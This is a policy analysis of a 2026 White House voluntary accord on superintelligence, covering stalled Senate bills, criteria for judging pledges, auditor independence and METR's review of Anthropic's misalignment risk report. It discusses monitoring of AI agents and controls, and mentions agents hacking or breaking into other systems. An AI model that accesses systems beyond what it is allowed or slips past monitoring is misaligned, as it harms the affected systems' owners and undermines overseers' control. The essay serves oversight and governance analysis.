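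The bipartisan bill was also in trouble before the accord. On 11 September, *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators disagreed about how far to go. Four days later, *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (Roll Call, 2026) described a Congress without consensus and a president still opposed to regulation. *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that by 16 September the chance to pass a bill before the November elections had almost gone. By the next day, the Senate had blocked the "kill switch" bill, even though a Republican, John Kennedy, had proposed it, as The Express Tribune (2026) reported in *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks*.

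The most useful evidence is *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026), a report from the early morning of 29 September, hours before the signing. It quotes Cruz as saying that "we don't yet have bipartisan agreement on that bill" and that the committee could not take it up until after the election. The talks had already stalled, so the signing can't have caused the standstill. Senators may have known that an accord was coming, but the reported disagreements were about the bill itself.

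The accord may still have reduced the pressure to restart the talks. Its signatories left open the possibility of writing its steps into law "over time", which gives politicians a reason to wait. Senator Thom Tillis, a Republican, seemed to see a pledge as a first step towards regulation. He described bringing companies together to work out "self-imposed regs" as part of getting the process started.

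It did not satisfy everyone. Senator Brian Schatz, who co-sponsored Warner's bill, asked whether companies approaching "the biggest IPOs in human history" would put safety ahead of their share price. Josh Hawley, a Republican, called for mandatory testing the same day. In October, Democrats proposed a framework for catastrophic risks and a bill to make it easier to sue developers, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Florida was trying to bar OpenAI from developing new models without independent safety guardrails.

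It is harder to say whether the earlier pledges delayed a federal law. The White House commitments were a stopgap until regulation arrived, but over three years later Congress had not passed any for frontier models. California and New York did pass laws while the same companies were bound by the same promises, so pledges don't always prevent legislation. California is a better comparison than the EU because the EU was already working on its AI Act before the first White House commitments.

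The comparison is imperfect because companies made their 2023 promises to the federal government, where the promises could have most reduced the pressure for a law. Showing that they did would require finding lawmakers who were ready to support a particular bill and changed their minds because of a pledge. Drafts, lobbying records and private letters from 2023 and 2024 would be better evidence than speeches, since a politician who never wanted a law can also praise a pledge.

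## Judging a new pledge, with the 2026 White House accord

Nobody can measure a pledge's effect when companies first sign it. Outsiders have only the text, the names of the signatories and what they know about how those companies already work, but that is enough to answer six questions about whether the pledge is likely to change anything. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is a useful test because it had no deadlines when six companies signed it on 29 September 2026, and they accepted some deadlines on 3 December.

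### Six questions to ask

A duty is specific if two people who disagree about a company would still reach the same verdict from the same records. Outsiders could mostly agree on which companies had published a safety framework after the Seoul summit, but nobody could say when a model had crossed Magic's threshold for biological weapons. Companies can game this test by being precise about something unimportant. For example, a chemical company in the Responsible Care programme could meet a requirement to reduce waste by using less paper in its offices.

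A pledge should have a deadline that names the day by which something finished must exist. Meta and Microsoft published their frameworks in the week before the Seoul deadline, whereas OpenAI gave itself four years to deliver computing power for safety research, with no interim deadlines. The easiest way to fake a deadline is to set a date for starting work but none for finishing it. A company can also submit a draft instead of a finished document, as xAI did.

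A new pledge goes beyond existing practice if at least one signatory has to start, stop or pay for something. Some signatories may already be doing what they promise, as OpenAI was when it promised the White House reports like the system cards it already published. A promise to continue an existing practice still has some value, because companies do drop good practices. AI21 Labs, for example, stopped disclosing its flagship model's energy use. A company can make old work look new by renaming an existing team, and a government can do so by choosing a baseline that predates the pledge, as the EPA did for its 33/50 programme.

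Outsiders can verify a promise if someone the company doesn't control can see the evidence and publish a conclusion. When companies scored zero for protecting their model weights under the 2023 commitments, nobody could tell whether they had neglected security or just hadn't disclosed what they did. A company can also fake openness by publishing a certificate without the report it is based on.

Breaking a pledge has consequences for a company if an outsider can name what the company would lose, who would impose the loss and why the company would expect them to. Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) pointed out that Trump's June order gave the government no authority to block a launch. OpenAI still accepted a restricted launch, two weeks after the Commerce Department had acted against Anthropic. Other penalties exist but are too small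 to matter much, as SB 53's may be for the largest developers.

The last question is whether anyone has the job of checking that companies comply. Rost uses a standard that requires an independent body able to observe a company's conduct, make the company justify it, and impose consequences. He rates the FDA, which regulates medical devices in the US, as strong on all three because it reviews devices before sale and can withdraw its authorisation afterwards. By contrast, companies in Responsible Care assessed their own progress. Even a law may not provide for checks. According to Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part II)*, critics of SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act complain that neither has a mechanism for proactively verifying compliance.

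Companies can also design their controls to satisfy whoever checks them. Cunningham (2025) argued in testimony to the House Financial Services Committee that this happened under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, the 2002 law that tightened American companies' financial controls after accounting scandals. He said companies had inadvertently designed controls "for auditability rather than effectiveness", which helps explain why they still often have to correct their published accounts.

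The number of yes answers is a poor measure of a pledge, because one no can make a yes elsewhere matter little. A penalty for breaking a promise will rarely apply if outsiders can't check whether the promise was kept, and a strict deadline changes nothing if every signatory already does what the pledge requires.

### What the six companies signed

The accord is under 400 words long and has four substantive points, according to AFP's *What's in Trump's AI deal and who has reacted?* (2026). Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) goes through them almost clause by clause. Each company promised to:

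1. run "robust internal controls" that monitor its models during training and deployment, in areas such as hacking, biological and chemical threats, and ensure that the models don't hack or access systems "in unintended ways";
2. empower an internal team to ensure that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems;
3. have an independent external auditor or evaluator assess whether the controls operate as intended;
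4. give an independent committee of its board the job of overseeing all this and receiving the reports.

The chief executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta and Nvidia signed the accord, as did Elon Musk for xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, signed for his company, and Trump also signed. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended the White House lunch where the executives agreed to the accord, but neither company signed it (Stan, 2026, *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*). Both companies had signed the 2023 White House commitments and the Seoul commitments.

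*How Zuckerberg shaped Trump's AI industry pledge* (Gold, 2026) reports that the idea came from Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, and House Speaker Mike Johnson, who talked at a state dinner the week before. Zuckerberg circulated a draft before the lunch. According to Stan, two people told Politico that Nvidia's Jensen Huang and administration officials had helped shape the text. A company that drafts its own commitments is unlikely to include many it would find hard to meet, though it also knows better than most officials what is practical.

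Trump called the accord "morally binding". It names no penalty, and when the companies signed it, it had no timetable.

### The answers on 29 September

Some of the duties were specific enough to check directly, such as having a board committee and an outside auditor. The duty to have "robust" controls was less specific, and it leaves the same means–ends gap, because the auditor tests the controls against what each company intends them to do. If a company designs a monitor to check 10% of what its AI agents do, and the auditor finds that it checks 10%, the company passes even though nobody is watching the other 90%.

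The clause on hacking is more demanding because it covers what the models do. Another incident like those before the accord would be hard to reconcile with it.

Whether the accord went beyond existing practice depends on the company. Deutscher (2026) reports in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* that the six companies had already adopted several of the practices. Anthropic's policy, for instance, already required outside review of its risk reports in certain circumstances. Nvidia probably had more to do, because METR had found no thresholds for dangerous capabilities in Nvidia's framework. The outside audit also differs a little from what companies promised the White House in 2023, which was that outsiders would test their models. Under the accord, outsiders also examine how each company manages its models.

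The bigger problem for model releases is that none of the four points requires a company to test a model before launch, publish a system card, or delay or withhold a model. A company whose auditor finds a broken control has to fix it but can keep selling the model in the meantime. In this respect the accord is weaker than the Seoul commitments, in which companies promised not to deploy a model whose risks stayed too high.

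The other answers were mostly no. The signatories wrote that the four layers would give the public confidence in the technology, but the reports go to each company's board, and no layer requires anyone to publish them. Trump did not make a penalty seem likely either. On the day of the signing, he promised never to "stifle" the technology's growth (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). He said that about ten people would "watch over the whole enterprise", but had not yet named them.

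Outside experts disagreed about whether this was enough. Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor at the University of Southern California, told Rugaber and colleagues that the accord was meant to balance regulation with the freedom to innovate, including in safety. Alex Pascal, who runs the Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society, said that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the risks. Pascal's argument is stronger, judging by the signed text, because the accord doesn't change what a company gains by launching first.

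### What changed in December

Trump announced a task force called the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October. *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026) reported that the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) would lead it. The task force had adopted its charter by 15 October, according to *White House’s AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026). Jay Clayton, the intelligence director, chairs it, and the FTC's Andrew Ferguson is one of three vice chairs.

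On 3 December the task force met the six companies, and the White House published the agreed dates. By 31 December each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor, and announce a roadmap and timeline for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls. It also "will aim" to have its independent board committee meet by then to review compliance, according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

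| Question | 29 September | 3 December |
|---|---|---|
| Is the duty specific? | Partly; nothing defines "robust" controls | Partly; each company will write minimum standards |
| Is it dated? | No | Yes for most steps, but only an aim for the board meeting and no date for finishing an audit |
| Does it go beyond existing practice? | For some companies | No change |
| Can outsiders verify it? | Hardly | A little better, because companies must announce a roadmap |
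| Does breaking it cost anything? | No stated penalty | No change |
| Does someone have the job of checking? | Trump had promised a committee | A task force exists, with no publicly known power to inspect |

The dates are an improvement, since anyone can now ask in January whether a company has hired its auditor. But Stan notes that the accord sets no deadline for finishing the audit. A company could sign a contract on 31 December, spend six months agreeing on the scope, and still be waiting for its first report in 2028 without having missed a deadline.

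The deadlines create another problem. The companies have until the last day of January to write their standards, and their board committees aim to meet by the same day. At that first meeting, directors may be judging compliance with standards that are only a few days old. They will probably have no findings from an auditor hired a month earlier, so it will be easy for them to conclude that their company is complying.

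A short deadline may also make the auditors less independent. The companies had 28 days, including Christmas, to hire an auditor. The quickest choice is a firm that already works for the company and has that business to lose.

Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) carries a report that still describes the accord as "nonbinding", and the deadlines came with no stated penalty. The FTC can sue companies that deceive consumers, so it might have a case against a company that broke a clear public promise, but nobody in the administration appears to have threatened such a suit. An internal promise about "minimum standards" would also be hard to enforce in court if the public had never seen the standards.

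### What "independent auditor" could mean

Financial auditing is the obvious model. NTIA's *Financial Assurance* (2024), from the US government's telecommunications agency, describes a standard-setting body that writes guidelines for assessing a company's accounts and an independent, certified professional who applies them. The accord's signatories have agreed to hire an independent professional, but they have not said whose standard that person will apply or what certification the job requires.

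The accord also allows either an "auditor" or an "evaluator", and the two can have very different skills. An auditor with a background in accounting or security would typically check whether a company follows its own procedures. A technical evaluator would try to make the model misbehave or slip past the company's monitoring. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, an article for Fortune, argues that AI audits need both kinds of expertise, and that two companies could keep the same promise with assessments of vastly different rigour.

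Four details would tell a reader much more than the word "independent".

| | A weak version the accord would allow | A stronger version |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the auditor? | The managers whose controls are under review | The board committee, or an outside body |
| Who pays? | The company, on a contract it can end at any time | A common fund, or a fixed fee over several years |
| What can the auditor see? | Policies and interviews with selected staff | Internal models, monitoring records and any staff the auditor asks for |
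| What does the public see? | A statement that an audit took place | The scope, the main findings and a note of anything withheld |

Who pays the auditor matters even if everyone is honest. Suppose an audit firm earns $2 million a year from an AI company and expects to keep the contract for five years. If a harsh report led the company to switch firms, the auditor could lose up to $8 million in later fees. Only six companies signed the accord, so an auditor known for harshness could also lose a large part of its market. A fund that all six paid into would weaken the incentive to be lenient, which is why the Brennan Center recommended one after its work on the 2024 elections accord.

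Access can be harder to get right. Desai gives the example of a company that agrees a narrow scope with its evaluator and receives a favourable report, which customers then take as an endorsement of the whole system. She also warns about firms that audit controls they helped to design. Neither practice would clearly break the accord. The December statement doesn't help, because the White House wrote only that companies would hire "an external auditor to monitor model safety". That sentence omits the word "independent", which is in the September text, and monitoring safety is a vaguer task than assessing whether controls work.

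Desai has a commercial interest because she is chief executive of Schellman, which sells accredited AI audits. Fortune discloses this above her article. Anyone can confirm her main point by reading the accord, which doesn't define who may act as an auditor. Her proposed remedies, minimum qualifications and accreditation, deserve more suspicion because they would bring work to firms like hers and might exclude non-profit evaluators or academics who understand the models better.

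The same caution applies to ready-made standards. Deutscher reports that the start-up AIUC released a framework for AI safety audits in 2025, with input from several AI companies and more than 250 executives at large corporations. The American accountants' professional body now offers it alongside a standard examination of security controls, with technical tests of AI agents every quarter. Regular retesting suits products that change this quickly. However, people who sell audits and AI companies that help write a standard both have reason to want one that many companies can pass.

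### What an outside review can settle

METR's review of Anthropic's risk report shows what a capable outsider can learn. Anthropic had concluded that, as of July 2026, the risk of its models causing catastrophic harm through misalignment (pursuing aims their developer didn't intend) was low. METR published its assessment of that part of the report on 20 October.

METR thought Anthropic was probably right that the risk was low, but it based this mainly on the models' limited abilities, and much less on Anthropic's safeguards or training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Unpublished examples also led METR to believe that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

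A pass-or-fail verdict would have hidden almost all of this. Anthropic could have truthfully announced that an outside reviewer agreed with it, and readers would have assumed that the safeguards were the reason. But if the models are safe mostly because they aren't capable enough to do great harm, the conclusion might not hold for the next model. METR's review appeared about three months after the date Anthropic's claim referred to, which is a long time in this industry.

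In its review, METR could also determine whether Anthropic's evidence supported its level of confidence, since an outsider can judge that by reading closely and asking for more, but it couldn't determine whether the models were in fact misaligned. METR was not confident that its own methods would have detected a higher risk. Better access would have reduced some of this uncertainty, but nobody yet has a test that reliably shows what a model will do when the stakes are real, so an auditor who promised more certainty than METR did would be less credible.

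Under the accord's wording, an auditor could skip the most useful parts of METR's work, because checking whether the controls operate as intended is a narrower task than checking whether the company has good grounds to call its models safe.

### What to look for in early 2027

Outsiders will be able to check several things within weeks of the first deadline, but some will be much better evidence than others.

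- The auditors' names. If a company names its auditor, outsiders can find out what other business the two have and whether the firm has ever tested a frontier model. A company that says only that it has hired someone has met the deadline, but nobody can judge the choice.
- New work in the roadmaps. A reader can compare each roadmap with the safety framework that the company had on 28 September. Controls that appear only in the roadmap suggest that the accord added something, although the company may have planned them anyway. A roadmap with no completion dates would repeat the accord's original weakness.
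- Numbers in the minimum standards. "We monitor our agents" tells outsiders very little. A company that published the share of agent activity it monitors, and how quickly staff must respond to an alert, would give its auditor something to measure. If all six companies adopt the same figures, their regular meetings are probably producing a shared standard, and it will be worth asking whether they settled on the level that the least careful member could already meet.
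- The reaction to a missed deadline. In the first week of February, the task force's behaviour may be more informative than the companies'. If a company has no auditor and officials say nothing, the dates carry no cost. Public criticism or a lost government contract would show that they do. A board committee that hasn't met is a poorer test, because the companies only said they would aim for that.
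- Microsoft and Amazon. If both hire similar auditors in the same months without having signed, customers or insurers may be driving the change more than the accord is. They may also be copying the signatories, so this comparison can raise doubts about the accord's effect but can't disprove it.
- An unfavourable finding. Auditors who look hard at six fast-moving companies should find some faults. If a year passes and no company has disclosed one, the likeliest explanations are narrow scopes or secret reports.
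- A launch that changes. The best evidence would be a model that a company delayed, restricted or altered because of something its auditor or board committee found, with an account from someone who knows why. The accord doesn't require this, so a company that did it would be going further than its promise.

Stan reported in October that the task force was working to a 120-day deadline, which would fall around 12 February if the count began when the task force adopted its charter. A public account by then of what each company had done would show that someone is checking, but only if it includes evidence beyond the companies' own assurances.

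Further incidents will be harder to interpret. If a company reports that one of its agents has broken into another system, its controls have failed at least once, but companies with better monitoring also find more failures. It helps to know who noticed the break-in and how long it took. If the company's own team catches the agent within an hour and reports it the next day, its controls partly work. A company that learns of the attack from the victim two months later has a more serious problem, which meeting a hiring deadline will not have fixed.
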